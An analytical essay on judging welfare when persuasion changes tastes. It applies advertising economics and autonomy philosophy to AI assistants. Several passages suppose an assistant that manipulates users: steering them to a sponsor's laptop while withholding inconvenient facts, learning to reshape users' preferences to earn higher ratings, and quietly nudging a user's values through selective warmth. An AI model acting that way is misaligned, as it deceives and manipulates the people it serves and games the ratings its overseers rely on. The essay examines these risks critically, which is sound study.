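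They first scored how well each programme's cast matched each viewer in age, sex and family status, then calculated how much better the chosen programme matched the viewer than the competing ones did. Among viewers who had seen no previews for any of the programmes on at the time, the average advantage was 0.071. Among those who had seen at least one preview for each programme, it was 0.292. If previews simply make programmes more attractive, that effect should largely cancel out in the second group, because those viewers had seen previews for all the alternatives.

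Anand and Shachar warn that this match score is crude. The two groups may also differ, since people who watch a lot of television see more previews and might choose more carefully what to watch. Their full model accounts for unobserved tastes and for people's tendency to stay on the same channel. It also allows previews both to inform viewers and to make programmes more attractive directly. In the model, a single preview reduces a viewer's chance of watching a programme that suits them poorly from 0.355 to 0.184, and makes them about 10% less likely to miss the programme that would suit them best.

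What viewers did after choosing a programme supports the same conclusion. Those who had seen more previews for a programme were less likely to switch away from it after the first 15 minutes. This result held when Anand and Shachar controlled for how much television each person watched. They take it to mean that information reduces regret.

This is better evidence of learning than a general rise in viewing would be, because a network doesn't want to persuade people not to watch. An irritating preview could drive viewers away, but there is no obvious reason why it would irritate mainly people whom the programme wouldn't suit. It is harder to rule out that previews polarise tastes. The model treats each viewer's taste for different kinds of programme as fixed, so if a preview full of explosions makes some viewers keener on action dramas and puts others off them for good, its effect on that week's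 viewing could look like better matching of viewers to programmes.

Finding that no one was deterred is weaker evidence. If everyone underestimates the Birch's eight-hour battery life, an honest correction will move everyone towards the Birch. Only people who had thought the battery lasted longer would move away.

Researchers could record what users need before the conversation and then see how each user's choice changes. Someone who often works for ten hours away from a socket should become less likely to buy the Birch, and someone who needs seven hours should become more likely to. Counting returns would also help, since sending back a laptop after a week is much like changing the channel after fifteen minutes.

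An assistant with a sponsor might have no such departures, because it could talk to the ten-hour user about the screen instead. Television networks also target their previews, for example by showing them during the programme just before the one promoted, but every viewer sees the same preview. If an assistant never turns anyone away from the sponsor's product, even people with needs that the product plainly can't meet, something is wrong with its advice. But the users' choices wouldn't show whether it had changed what they wanted or just withheld an inconvenient fact.

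### What do the experts buy?

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin for $1.99. The dosage, directions and active ingredient were the same. People who buy Bayer may get something for the extra money, such as reliability or the comfort of a familiar name, or they may be making a mistake. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) tried to find out which by looking at what experts buy for themselves.

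"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" uses purchases that American households scanned at home between 2004 and 2011, together with surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. National brands made up 26% of the average household's headache remedy purchases, but only 9% of pharmacists'. Shoppers who could name the active ingredients of all the national brands in the survey were also 19 percentage points more likely to buy a store brand than those who could name none. This estimate adjusts for income, other demographic differences, and where and when people shopped.

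The gap measures other people's mistakes only if experts and non-experts would want the same thing if they knew the same facts. But pharmacists may have different tastes. They might be thriftier, or get less comfort from a famous name. Bronnenberg and colleagues ran several checks for this, mostly on pharmacists and physicians as a combined group. That group was 15 percentage points more likely than comparable shoppers to buy store-brand headache remedies.

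| What else might explain the gap | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income or social status | Compare health professionals with lawyers | Pharmacists, physicians and nurses all bought more store brands than lawyers |
| Staff discounts or free samples | Look only at people not currently employed | The gap was still 14 points |
| Different tastes in medicine | Compare choices of active ingredient and of tablets or caplets | Health professionals chose much like others |
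| A general liking for store brands | Compare purchases of salt, sugar and baking soda | No clear gap, and probably none above 5 points |
| Something about the job apart from knowledge | Look only at people who knew all the ingredients and thought store brands just as safe | The gap fell to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

These checks make a difference in knowledge the most likely explanation, but two of them are less conclusive than they look. People who think store brands are just as safe have little reason to pay for a national brand, whatever their job, so restricting the comparison to them would shrink gaps with many different causes. In the check on salt and sugar, chefs bought store brands for 77% of these staples, against 60% for the average shopper, as one would expect of food experts. But chefs were also 11 points more likely than comparable shoppers to buy store-brand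 headache remedies. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the chefs' knowledge carries over to medicine, but chefs may also just care less about brands.

Any remaining difference in how much people care about quality should work against the finding that physicians buy fewer national brands. If national brands were better and physicians cared more about the quality of medicine, they would buy more of them. But this argument doesn't rule out the possibility that experts buy fewer because they value the comfort of a familiar name less.

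The results don't imply that brands are always a waste of money, since even experts were willing to pay for the brand in most of the 241 food and drink categories. Being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand in these categories by an average of only 2%. If American shoppers had always bought a store brand when there was a comparable one, they would have spent $44 billion less a year on packaged goods, but that figure gives the brand itself no value. The estimate is smaller when experts are the standard. If everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and physicians do, and prices stayed the same, consumer surplus would rise by 4% of total spending on them.

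A deeper limitation is that comparing shoppers' choices with experts' can't distinguish persuasion from false information. Bronnenberg and colleagues use "misinformation" for every kind of error that makes a shopper's choice differ from an expert's. In one version of their model, the shopper gives some weight to packaging when the correct weight is zero. An advertisement that led shoppers to give packaging this weight would be persuasive, whereas a false claim that Bayer works faster would be misleading. Both would make shoppers buy more Bayer than pharmacists do.

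This approach also can't deal with beliefs that make themselves true. If trusting Bayer makes someone's headache go away faster, telling them that the store brand is just as good could take away that benefit. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is a particular worry with medicines because brand names are known to have placebo effects.

Brand-name manufacturers have limited reason to close the knowledge gap, because facts about what aspirin does can also help sell the cheaper version. Anderson and colleagues found that painkiller brands facing strong generic competition put less information in their advertisements.

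Researchers could test an assistant in this way by giving experts the same options and needs as the users and checking whether the users' choices move closer to the experts' after a conversation. This would work better for aspirin than for laptops. A pharmacist's choice between two identical drugs is a good guide for almost anyone, but an engineer may want a laptop that is easy to take apart, and most people don't. Even with aspirin, the test would not distinguish a user who has learned that the ingredients are the same from one who buys the store brand only because the assistant said so.

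### What happens after people find out for themselves?

Researchers can also inform some people and watch what they do, instead of finding people who are already informed. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2018), in *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, did this with food at Mariano's, a supermarket chain in the Chicago area. At 36 sessions in October 2014, shoppers did a blind taste test of a national brand and the chain's own version of cookies, Greek yogurt or ice cream, depending on the session. They swiped their loyalty cards first, so the researchers could look up what they bought in the months before and after.

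Before tasting, 81% agreed that the chain's products were at least as good as the national brands, but only 44% expected to prefer the store brand in the test. When they tasted both, 72% preferred it. People switched in both directions, as Anand and Shachar would expect from information. Of the 371 people who had expected to prefer the national brand, 63% chose the store brand, while 18% of the 293 who had expected to prefer the store brand chose the national one.

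The researchers compared the participants' later purchases with those of people who had shopped in the same stores on the same days but hadn't taken part. Before the test, the store brand made up about 8% of purchases.

| Time since the taste test | Increase in the store brand's share |
|---|---|
| First week | 15 points |
| Second to fourth week | 8 points |
| After that, up to about five months | 2 points |

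When the researchers divided the later months into four-week periods, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero after eight weeks.

People chose whether to stop at the tasting table, so the participants may have differed from other shoppers. This is less of a concern because the two groups' purchases had followed a similar trend before the test. The table may also have simply reminded people that the store brand existed. Leaving out people who bought the product on the day of the test reduced the first week's effect by several points. But the effect was much larger among people who had liked the store brand more than they expected, and a reminder alone wouldn't explain that.

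The reason the effect faded is less clear. In most models of learning, including Ackerberg's, people keep what they have learned. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders suggest that shoppers forgot. But shoppers might instead have remembered the tasting and gone back to the national brand because they enjoy buying it, which the complementary view allows. Either way, how long an effect lasts is a poor guide to whether it was informative, because people can forget facts quickly and keep acquired tastes for life.

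How people get the information also matters. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders cite earlier studies in which shoppers still tended to pick the national brand after being told that the store brand was objectively comparable. An assistant can mostly only tell people things. If it truthfully says that a cheaper yogurt is just as good and the user buys the usual one anyway, the user may prefer the usual one or may not have believed the assistant.

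Following an assistant's users for several months would at least show which changes last. Suppose some users switch to Birch-brand accessories, then return to their old brands after eight weeks. They may have forgotten what they learned about Birch, or their enthusiasm for its looks may have worn off. The purchases would be the same in both cases, so the researchers would have to ask the users what they remember and how much they still care about looks.

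## If tastes change, whose tastes should measure the gain or loss?

If the researchers do ask, and find that the assistant has made its users care more about how a laptop looks, they still won't know whether the users are better or worse off. The user who bought the Birch after the talk about looks would otherwise have bought an Alder. Whether that change was good depends on which weights we use to judge it.

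The laptops' scores from before and after that talk allow three comparisons.

| Standard | Alder (what the user would have bought) | Birch (what the user bought) | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: earlier tastes for both | 25 | 24 | −1 |
| Subsequent: later tastes for both | 29 | 33 | +4 |
| Changing: earlier tastes for the Alder, later tastes for the Birch | 25 | 33 | +8 |

Half of the 8 points under the changing standard don't depend on switching laptops. If the user had listened to the talk and still bought the Alder, this standard would have recorded a gain of 4, because the Alder's score rose from 25 to 29. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether gains of this kind are real.

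### By earlier tastes, the price has to fall

Braithwaite (1928) judged advertising by the tastes consumers had before it influenced them. She showed that, by this standard, advertising that increases demand for a monopolist's product can help consumers only if the price falls.

Suppose there are 100 people on a beach, and the only kiosk sells iced tea. The most each person would pay for a cup is their type × g dollars. The types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and g measures how appealing the tea is to everyone. At first g is 1, so the values run from nothing to $1. The kiosk charges 60 cents, and 40 people buy a cup.

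A poster then raises g to 1.2, so everyone values the tea 20% more. If the price stays at 60 cents, 50 people buy. Before the poster, the ten new buyers would have paid only 50 to 60 cents, so by their earlier tastes they lose an average of 5 cents each, or 50 cents in total. The other 40 buyers pay the same price for the same tea, so they gain nothing to offset that loss.

A large enough price cut would leave buyers as a group better off, judged by their earlier tastes. If the kiosk charged 59 cents, they would still be 8 cents worse off. At 58 cents, they would be 35 cents better off.

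A seller that has just made its product more popular has little reason to cut the price, unless the extra sales make production much cheaper. But persuasion aimed at particular people can give it a reason. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) study advertising that raises each person's valuation of a product by a chosen amount. They count conversations with language models as one possible form of this advertising.

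In the kiosk example, suppose each cup costs 20 cents to make, and a campaign reaches only the people who value the tea at between 19 and 40 cents, raising their valuations to exactly 40 cents. The kiosk then cuts its price from 60 cents to 40, because selling 81 cups at 40 cents brings a profit of $16.20, slightly more than the $16 from selling 40 cups at 60 cents. Judged by people's earlier tastes, the 21 who were persuaded lose about $2.20 in total, but total consumer surplus rises from $8 to about $15.80.

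A seller in control of the campaign would instead pick a high price and persuade the people whose valuations are just below it, so that it could charge more without losing many customers. In Dai and Koh's example, valuations run from 0 to 1 and the product costs nothing to make. The price is 0.50 without advertising, 0.57 if the seller has to raise everyone's valuation equally, and about 0.82 if it can target people individually. A campaign designed to help consumers, as judged by their earlier tastes, would lower the price to about 0.27. Even then, persuasion has no advantage over carefully chosen information about the product.

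### Why a monopolist advertises too much by either fixed standard

Braithwaite's condition concerns only consumers. In 1978, Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman added the seller's profit and asked whether a monopolist advertises more than is good for buyers and seller together. As Bagwell explains, they required only that the same tastes, not necessarily the earlier ones, be the measure before and after the advertising.

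Suppose the poster costs $3 and the kiosk can choose its price. At price P, it sells 100 × (1 − P ÷ g) cups and earns P − 0.20 on each. Its profit is highest when P is halfway between the cost of a cup and g, the highest value anyone puts on one. That price is (0.20 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = $0.60 before the poster and (0.20 + 1.20) ÷ 2 = $0.70 after it.

| | Before the poster | After the poster |
|---|---|---|
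| Price | $0.60 | $0.70 |
| Cups sold | 40 | 41.67 |
| Profit before paying for the poster | 40 × $0.40 = $16.00 | 41.67 × $0.50 = $20.83 |

Profit rises by $4.83, or $1.83 after the kiosk has paid for the poster, so the kiosk puts it up.

The buyers' net benefit is the average value of a cup minus the price, multiplied by the number of cups. Before the poster, the buyers' types run from 0.6 to 1 and average 0.80. Afterwards, they run from 0.583 to 1 and average 0.792. A cup is worth the buyer's type under the earlier tastes and 1.2 times that under the later tastes.

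| Consumer surplus | Before the poster | After the poster |
|---|---|---|
| By earlier tastes | 40 × (0.80 − 0.60) = $8.00 | 41.67 × (0.792 − 0.70) = $3.82 |
| By later tastes | 40 × (0.96 − 0.60) = $14.40 | 41.67 × (0.95 − 0.70) = $10.42 |

Adding the change in profit gives the net effect on the buyers and the kiosk together.

| Standard | Change in consumer surplus | Change in profit | Net change |
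|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 3.82 − 8.00 = −$4.18 | +$1.83 | −$2.35 |
| Subsequent | 10.42 − 14.40 = −$3.98 | +$1.83 | −$2.15 |
| Changing | 10.42 − 8.00 = +$2.42 | +$1.83 | +$4.25 |

Earlier and later tastes give nearly the same answer because the price rise only moves money from the buyers to the kiosk. That transfer cancels out, so the poster's only net effect is the sale of 1.67 more cups. Each cup is worth about 59 cents by earlier tastes and 71 cents by later ones, and costs 20 cents to make. The extra cups therefore add a net benefit of only $0.65 or $0.85, well below the poster's $3 cost.

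Dixit and Norman's general result comes from the same reasoning. Suppose a small campaign raises the price slightly. People who were already buying lose the price rise on every unit, whichever tastes we use. The new buyers are people for whom the product is worth roughly what it costs, so each of them gains or loses very little. There are also few of them, which means that we can ignore their total gain or loss. This leaves

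net change ≈ change in profit − (initial quantity × price rise)

For the kiosk, this gives 1.83 − (40 × 0.10) = −$2.17, which lies between the two exact figures.

The formula also explains why a monopolist advertises too much. A profit-maximizing seller advertises until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point, only the loss from the price rise remains in the formula. If the seller cut its advertising slightly and lowered its price to match, it would lose almost nothing and its customers would gain. It has no reason to do so, because it counts the extra money from existing customers as a gain, even though that money is only a transfer from them to the seller.

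The result applies only where advertising raises the price, and Bagwell finds mixed evidence on whether it does. Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, considers the case where the price stays the same. Whether there is too much advertising then depends on whether the last unit sold is truly worth less than its price. The monopolist advertises too much if people's true tastes are the ones they would have without any advertising, because the last unit is then worth less than its price. It advertises too little if their true tastes are the ones they would have after unlimited advertising, because the last unit is then worth more. Schmalensee calls the usual verdict circular, because taking unadvertised tastes as the true ones already assumes that advertising pushes demand too high.

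His point matters for the kiosk too. The poster does harm when judged by people's tastes just before or just after seeing it, but it might not by some other set of tastes. If people's true tastes made the tea worth more than about 3.4 times what they thought it was worth before the poster, the 1.67 extra cups would justify the $3. That seems unlikely for iced tea, but more plausible for something people come to appreciate slowly, such as opera.

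### The disputed $6.40

The changing standard turns a loss of $2.15 into a gain of $4.25. The $6.40 difference comes entirely from the 40 cups that people were already buying. These cups are worth an average of 80 cents each by earlier tastes and 96 cents by later tastes, and 40 × $0.16 = $6.40. A fixed standard gives each of these cups the same value before and after the poster, so it doesn't count this increase.

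Fisher and McGowan (1979), in *Advertising and Welfare*, objected to leaving out what the original buyers may gain. People may value the advertising itself or the prestige it gives the product. If the poster shows a film star holding the tea, and people feel more glamorous drinking it, the 40 original buyers get something they didn't get before.

Dixit and Norman (1979), in a reply of the same title, agreed that the real issue was whether people have preferences about advertising itself or advertising only shifts their preferences about goods. They suspected that some economists would adopt the idea that people value advertising once they saw what the alternative implied. Becker and Murphy later treated tastes as fixed and advertising as one of the things people consume, which Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (1997), regard as consistent with that prediction.

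Counting the $6.40 also reverses the conclusion about monopolists. The poster then creates $4.25 of value, but the kiosk keeps only $1.83 of it. The keenest buyer values a cup 20 cents more than before, but the kiosk raises its price by only 10 cents because a bigger increase would drive away too many less keen buyers. Since the kiosk can't collect the whole benefit, it has too little reason to advertise. Bagwell shows that, by the changing standard, a monopolist always advertises too little if more advertising wouldn't raise the price, and may advertise too little even if it would. A seller that could charge each customer a different price would collect more of the benefit and come closer to the right amount of advertising.

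Shapiro (1980), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, found a problem with Dixit and Norman's calculation that remains even if we judge welfare by people's tastes after the advertising. The calculation assumes that, before the advertising, the product already went to the people who would value it most by those later tastes. With more than one consumer, that may not be true.

Suppose a cup costs 60 cents to make. Ann values it at 70 cents and Ben at 50, so the seller charges 70 cents and Ann buys it. A campaign then raises Ben's valuation to 90 cents and leaves Ann's alone. The seller charges 90 cents, and Ben buys the cup. Dixit and Norman's method credits the campaign with no benefit, because one cup is sold both before and after it. But the cup now goes to Ben instead of Ann, which is a gain of 20 cents by later tastes, possibly enough to outweigh the cost of the campaign,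 and a loss of 20 cents by earlier tastes. The kiosk example avoids this complication because the poster multiplies everyone's valuation by the same factor, so the people who like the tea most are the same before and after.

### When the extra value is real

Some advertising raises demand without changing anyone's tastes. Suppose the $3 poster tells 20 more people that the kiosk exists, instead of making the tea more appealing, and their tastes are like everyone else's. The price stays at 60 cents and eight of them buy a cup. The buyers gain $1.60 in total consumer surplus and the kiosk makes an extra $3.20, so the gain after paying for the poster is $1.80. Tastes don't change, so all three standards give this figure.

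In such a case, the old demand curve is an incomplete record of tastes. The eight new customers value the tea at 80 cents a cup on average, but the curve doesn't reflect this because they hadn't heard of the tea. If we treat the curve as complete, nobody who wasn't already buying valued a cup at more than 60 cents, and the new customers seem to have overpaid. Bagwell cites this kind of case as one justification for counting the full increase in demand.

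But information doesn't always justify that. If a daily drinker learns from the poster that the tea contains less sugar than they thought, they will be willing to pay more for it. The tea was just as good for them before they knew, so their higher valuation isn't a new benefit, apart from any pleasure they take in the news.

Prestige can be a new benefit if people really enjoy the product more. Bagwell reports that Len Nichols showed in 1985, for a related model, that advertising makes consumers better off if it raises the prestige they get from each unit by a larger percentage than it raises the price. In the kiosk example, the tea's appeal rises by 20% and its price by about 17%, and consumers do gain by the changing standard. But as Bagwell points out, the prestige a product provides is hard to observe. The kiosk's sales would be the same whether the film star had made the tea more enjoyable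 or only made people want it more.

Prestige can also start from a false claim. In *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, Steedman imagines an advertisement that falsely claims a product is in fashion. If enough people believe the claim, it becomes true. The buyers then have the fashionable product they were promised, but they got it because they believed something false.

The changing standard goes most seriously wrong when advertising makes people unhappy without the product. What someone would pay for hair dye measures how much better they would feel with dyed hair than with grey hair. Suppose a person would pay $2 for a dye that costs $5, so they don't buy it. Then a campaign makes them ashamed of going grey, without telling them anything new. Grey hair now feels $8 worse, so they would pay $10 for the dye, and they buy it. Their consumer surplus rises from zero to $5, which is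 a gain by the changing standard. But the dye has only removed a shame that the campaign created. Compared with their life before the campaign, they are $3 worse off, because they have paid $5 for dyed hair that they valued at $2.

Saying that the user gained 8 points from the Birch also assumes that a point means the same before and after the conversation. If a person's weights all doubled, their choices would stay the same, but by the changing standard, everything they owned would have become twice as good. Alston and colleagues found a version of this problem when estimating the effects of meat advertising in Australia. In one common way of modeling how advertising changes demand, the measured effect on consumers depends on the choice of units, though a real gain would not.

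Steedman considers judging a change by both sets of tastes and hoping that they agree. Sometimes they must, as when a seller in one of his examples uses part of its stock to promote the rest, and the buyer ends up with less of both traded goods. The buyer is then worse off by any ordinary tastes. But the laptop user loses 1 point by the initial standard and gains 4 by the subsequent one. Averaging the two numbers would not resolve the disagreement, because the weight given to each set of tastes would be arbitrary.

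### Which tastes satisfaction ratings use

A company that asks users a month later whether they are happy with their laptop measures only their later tastes. So does a researcher who lets people choose between keeping a book a chatbot sold them and taking cash. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses later tastes deliberately, in a proposal for how AI systems should deal with changing preferences. One of its requirements is "reflective endorsement", the degree to which a person still supports what happened, judged by the preferences they hold at the end. Its stated reason is that people may regret what satisfied them at the time and come to approve of what felt burdensome.

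Later tastes are useful for finding advice that people regret. If the Birch's battery dies after three hours, or the user's interest in looks fades within a week, the user's rating after a month should be low. But that rating will miss persuasion that lasts, because a user who still cares about looks will still be pleased with the Birch.

The subsequent standard also requires more information than a rating usually gives, because it compares the Birch with the Alder and most ratings cover only what the user bought. If ratings followed the scores, the company couldn't use them to tell whether a user got the honest correction about the battery or the talk about looks.

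Comparing ratings between two versions of an assistant makes the problem worse, because each version is judged by the tastes it produced. An assistant that taught people to admire whatever laptop they already owned could get better ratings than one that found them a better laptop. Developers who train an assistant to earn high ratings may therefore reward it for changing its users, even if nobody intends that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) warns that under standard objectives such influence will often be the best strategy. The paper traces the problem of changing tastes in economics to a 1953 paper by John Harsanyi.

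Using only earlier tastes is also risky. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a system that optimises for a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate them in undesirable ways. For example, an assistant that aims to satisfy a user's current wants has an incentive to discourage the user from changing their mind. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) rejects later satisfaction as a sufficient test, but does not return to earlier tastes. It argues that satisfying a preference a system has induced is not the same as the flourishing that comes from an informed commitment a person endorses on reflection and can still revise.

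The kiosk's figures apply only partly to assistants. Most of the buyers' loss came from paying 10 cents more for tea they were already buying, but one conversation about laptops won't change the Birch's price. Without a price rise, Dixit and Norman's argument that firms advertise too much doesn't apply. The loss Braithwaite describes remains, because the user has still bought something they valued less by their earlier tastes. But if millions of people use the same assistant, its influence could be large enough to move prices.

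The maker of the Birch also competes with the Alder rather than holding a monopoly, so much of its profit from an extra sale is profit that the Alder's maker loses. This could make the overall result worse than in the kiosk example. Dixit and Norman also studied markets with several firms, and Bagwell reports that they found advertising could be excessive even when it lowered prices, because each firm ignores the losses of the rivals whose customers it takes.

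Persuasion by an assistant may also cost almost nothing. If the kiosk's poster were free, the net gain would be $0.65 by the initial standard and $0.85 by the subsequent one, because, as in Glaeser and Ujhelyi's model, the high price had kept sales too low. But the buyers would lose about $4. The total can rise simply because a sponsor gains more than the user loses, so for an assistant that is supposed to act on the user's behalf, the effect on the user is more informative than the total.

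Finally, some users want an assistant to change their tastes. Someone who hates running may ask for help in learning to enjoy it. If this works, and they give up an hour of television every evening to run, each evening will count as a loss under the weights they started with. But those weights leave out their original wish to become someone who likes running.

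## Is there a standard that does not depend on which tastes come first?

Someone who asks for help in learning to enjoy running has chosen the change in advance, but most changes in what people care about are less deliberate. Suppose Ruth, an accountant, starts using an assistant for help with spreadsheets. The conversations drift to her evenings and how tired she is, and after eight months she turns down a promotion and asks for a four-day week. Her beliefs about the two jobs haven't changed, but she now cares less about her career and more about her free time. She is glad of the change, though before the conversations she would have called it giving up.

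Suppose the promotion scores 9 for career and 3 for leisure, and the four-day week scores 4 and 8. Ruth's weights start at 3 for career and 1 for leisure, and end at 2 and 3.

| | Promotion | Four-day week |
|---|---|---|
| By her weights before the talks | 3×9 + 1×3 = 30 | 3×4 + 1×8 = 20 |
| By her weights after the talks | 2×9 + 3×3 = 27 | 2×4 + 3×8 = 32 |

Ruth has lost 10 points by her earlier weights and gained 5 by her later ones. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have looked for a way to judge such a change without favoring either set of weights.

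### Could her tastes have stayed the same?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that economists never need to say that tastes have changed. In their theory, people use goods to produce what they actually want, such as prestige, and skill helps them do it. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at listening, so each hour gives them more enjoyment. Because enjoyment now takes less time to produce, they produce more of it, just as people buy more of a good when its price falls.

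Ruth may have become better at leisure in the same way. Suppose an hour off costs her $40 in pay. When she didn't know what to do with a free evening, an hour gave her one unit of enjoyment, at a cost of $40. Now an hour gives her three units, at about $13 each. Advertising likewise makes prestige cheaper by increasing how much of it each unit of the product gives.

We can reproduce Ruth's scores exactly by assuming that she has always given prestige a weight of 3 and enjoyment a weight of 1, and that each career point now brings her two-thirds as much prestige as before and each leisure point three times as much enjoyment. On this assumption her tastes never changed, so we can compare the promotion before the talks with the four-day week after them. Her score has risen from 30 to 32, a gain of 2. The changing standard gives the same figure, but this comparison uses a single set of tastes.

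The theory also covers harmful habits. In Stigler and Becker's account of heroin, each dose reduces the euphoria from later doses, so users take more. Stigler and Becker suggest using price elasticity to tell good habits from bad. Ruth may be taking more time off because each hour gives her more, or because each hour gives her less, as can happen with scrolling on a phone. Their analysis would suggest that she has become better at leisure if her time off changes a lot with its cost, and that leisure has become less satisfying if it changes little.

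*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) includes advertising in the utility function, the formula that gives a person's satisfaction from everything they have. A simple version is U(x, y, A), where x is the amount of the advertised product, y is everything else and A is the advertising. The advertising is a complement to the product if it increases the satisfaction that one more unit of the product adds. The function never changes. If we treat the talks as the advertising, Ruth's table becomes a single function of her job and the talks. The talks are a complement to the four-day week because they move it from 10 points below the promotion to 5 points above it.

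An advertisement in this model can lower a person's satisfaction and still sell the product, so it is partly unfair to object, as critics do, that a theory with fixed tastes makes it impossible by definition for a change in tastes to do harm. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, points out that advertisements that make people discontented with what they own are complements too. Suppose the talks also left Ruth with a nagging fear of wasting her life, which lowers the value of either job by 8 points. After the talks, the promotion is worth 19 to her and the four-day week 24. She still prefers the four-day week by 5 points, but she has gone from 30 to 24. She would choose the same job without the fear, so we can't tell from her choice whether the talks helped her.

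Quiggin's test is whether people would pay for the advertising. It is a good if they would and a bad if someone has to pay them to put up with it, and he thinks most advertising is a bad. Ruth does pay for her assistant, but she subscribed for the spreadsheets. What she would pay for the talks themselves depends on when we ask her. Beforehand, she might have paid to avoid an assistant that would talk her out of a promotion, but now she might pay to keep it.

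If her utility function never changed, at least one of these answers must be wrong. If the later one is right, the earlier Ruth must have misjudged what the talks would do for her. On this theory, she could not have foreseen exactly how she would change and still had good reason to object. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis can't be proved directly and defend it as a fruitful way of explaining behaviour. That may be a good reason to build models with fixed tastes, but it isn't evidence that Ruth's earlier objection was a mistake.

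### Does it matter where a want came from?

Ruth didn't come to value leisure on her own, and Galbraith would have counted that against her taste for it. He used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. *The Dependence Effect* imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons just turn up, it makes sense to look for the goods that will satisfy him. But if he raised the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up, he might do better with fewer demons.

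The argument is about how much credit production deserves. We normally value producing more because it satisfies wants. But if production also creates those wants, satisfying them only makes up for a lack that production itself caused. Galbraith drew the strong conclusion that if a person's wants are urgent, "they must be original with himself" (quoted in Lipton, *The Mythology of Affluence*).

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He thought people are probably born with few wants beyond food, shelter and sex, and learn the rest from others. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had ever written one, but it doesn't follow that literature is unimportant.

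Hayek's reply defeats the principle that Lipton quotes. Ruth's ambition wasn't original with her either. She may have got it from her parents, or from a firm that treats its partners like royalty. If only original wants counted, we would have to ignore her ambition as well as her wish for leisure.

Galbraith's point about credit still holds. Suppose the assistant made Ruth feel that an evening without conversation was empty, then filled her evenings with conversation. Her satisfaction would be like the relief hair dye brings someone whom an advertising campaign has made ashamed of going grey. This would be especially worrying if the assistant's developer earned more the longer users talked to it.

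Hayek accepted that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine what people want, but he denied that they could, because each producer is only one influence among many. His argument is less reassuring if Ruth discusses her life only with the assistant, and not also with friends and colleagues. So the origin of a want can be a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the four-day week is better for her.

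### Is it enough that she is glad?

Ruth wants more leisure and approves of wanting it. Philosophers call a want about one's own wants a second-order desire. In 1982, Robert Arrington used this idea to defend advertising. He argued that a desire is autonomous, or truly a person's own, if the person accepts it on reflection, and that most of the desires advertising gave him passed this test. His evidence, quoted in Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation*, was that he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse". Ruth's taste for leisure also passes the test, because she approves of it.

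Crisp replied in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987) that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and for no good reason. He thought most people have a strong second-order desire not to be treated like that. Ruth might therefore approve of her love of leisure but object to how she got it. Crisp wasn't against all persuasion. Steedman notes, in discussing him, that people who go to a play or a sermon may be glad if it persuades them.

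Part of Crisp's objection is that people can't weigh a reason they are unaware of. If a cola advertisement works by linking the drink to an unconscious wish to be young, the buyer can't ask whether that wish is a good reason to buy cola. Similarly, if the assistant pointed out that Ruth hadn't seen her sister for a year, she could decide how much that mattered, but if it was just a little warmer whenever she complained about work, it gave her no reason to weigh.

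Arrington also argued that advertisers don't control people, because controlling an action means ensuring that every condition necessary for it is met. An advertisement for cola, for example, doesn't make anyone thirsty. Crisp answered with the example of an evil genius who makes someone dance a jig by exploiting a desire they already have. The genius clearly controls the dancer without having created that desire. So the fact that Ruth was already tired doesn't show that the assistant left her free to decide.

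Richard Lippke raised a deeper problem in 1989 when he argued that advertising encourages people to accept a whole consumer way of life uncritically. If it succeeds, they will approve of the desires that go with that life. In the same way, the assistant may have given Ruth both a taste for leisure and the idea that ambition is shallow. Her approval of that taste would then be another effect of the talks rather than an independent check on them. Asking whether she approves of her approval wouldn't help, because the talks could have shaped that too.

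Aylsworth therefore adopts John Christman's test, which is based on how a desire developed. A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted it if they had paid attention to it. Their reflection must also be at least minimally rational and free of anything that inhibits it. Under this test, even a desire produced by manipulation can be autonomous if the person accepts the manipulation or would accept it.

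This test is better than Arrington's because it takes account of the warmth as well as the result. But whoever judges the process still has tastes. Suppose we show Ruth a record of how the assistant responded to each complaint. She may say "thank goodness it did", although a year earlier she would have been appalled. The requirement of uninhibited reflection deals with people who can no longer think critically, but Ruth may be thinking clearly from her new values.

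The test is more informative when she objects. If Ruth is appalled by the record even now, when her tastes probably favour the assistant as much as they ever will, that is strong evidence against what it did.

### What if we count only the choices she would never reverse?

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists could rely on the choices a person makes consistently instead of the person's true tastes. People's choices often depend on things that don't change the options, such as their order on a menu or the time of day. Such an influence is now usually called a frame. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, in any frame that the analyst admits as evidence.

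We can treat "before the talks" and "after the talks" as two frames and add Ruth's existing job, which scores 5 for career and 3 for leisure.

| | Existing job | Promotion | Four-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the talks | 18 | 30 | 20 |
| After the talks | 19 | 27 | 32 |

Under the rule, both new jobs are better than her existing one, because she would choose either over it in both frames. But neither new job is better than the other, because she would choose the promotion in one frame and the four-day week in the other.

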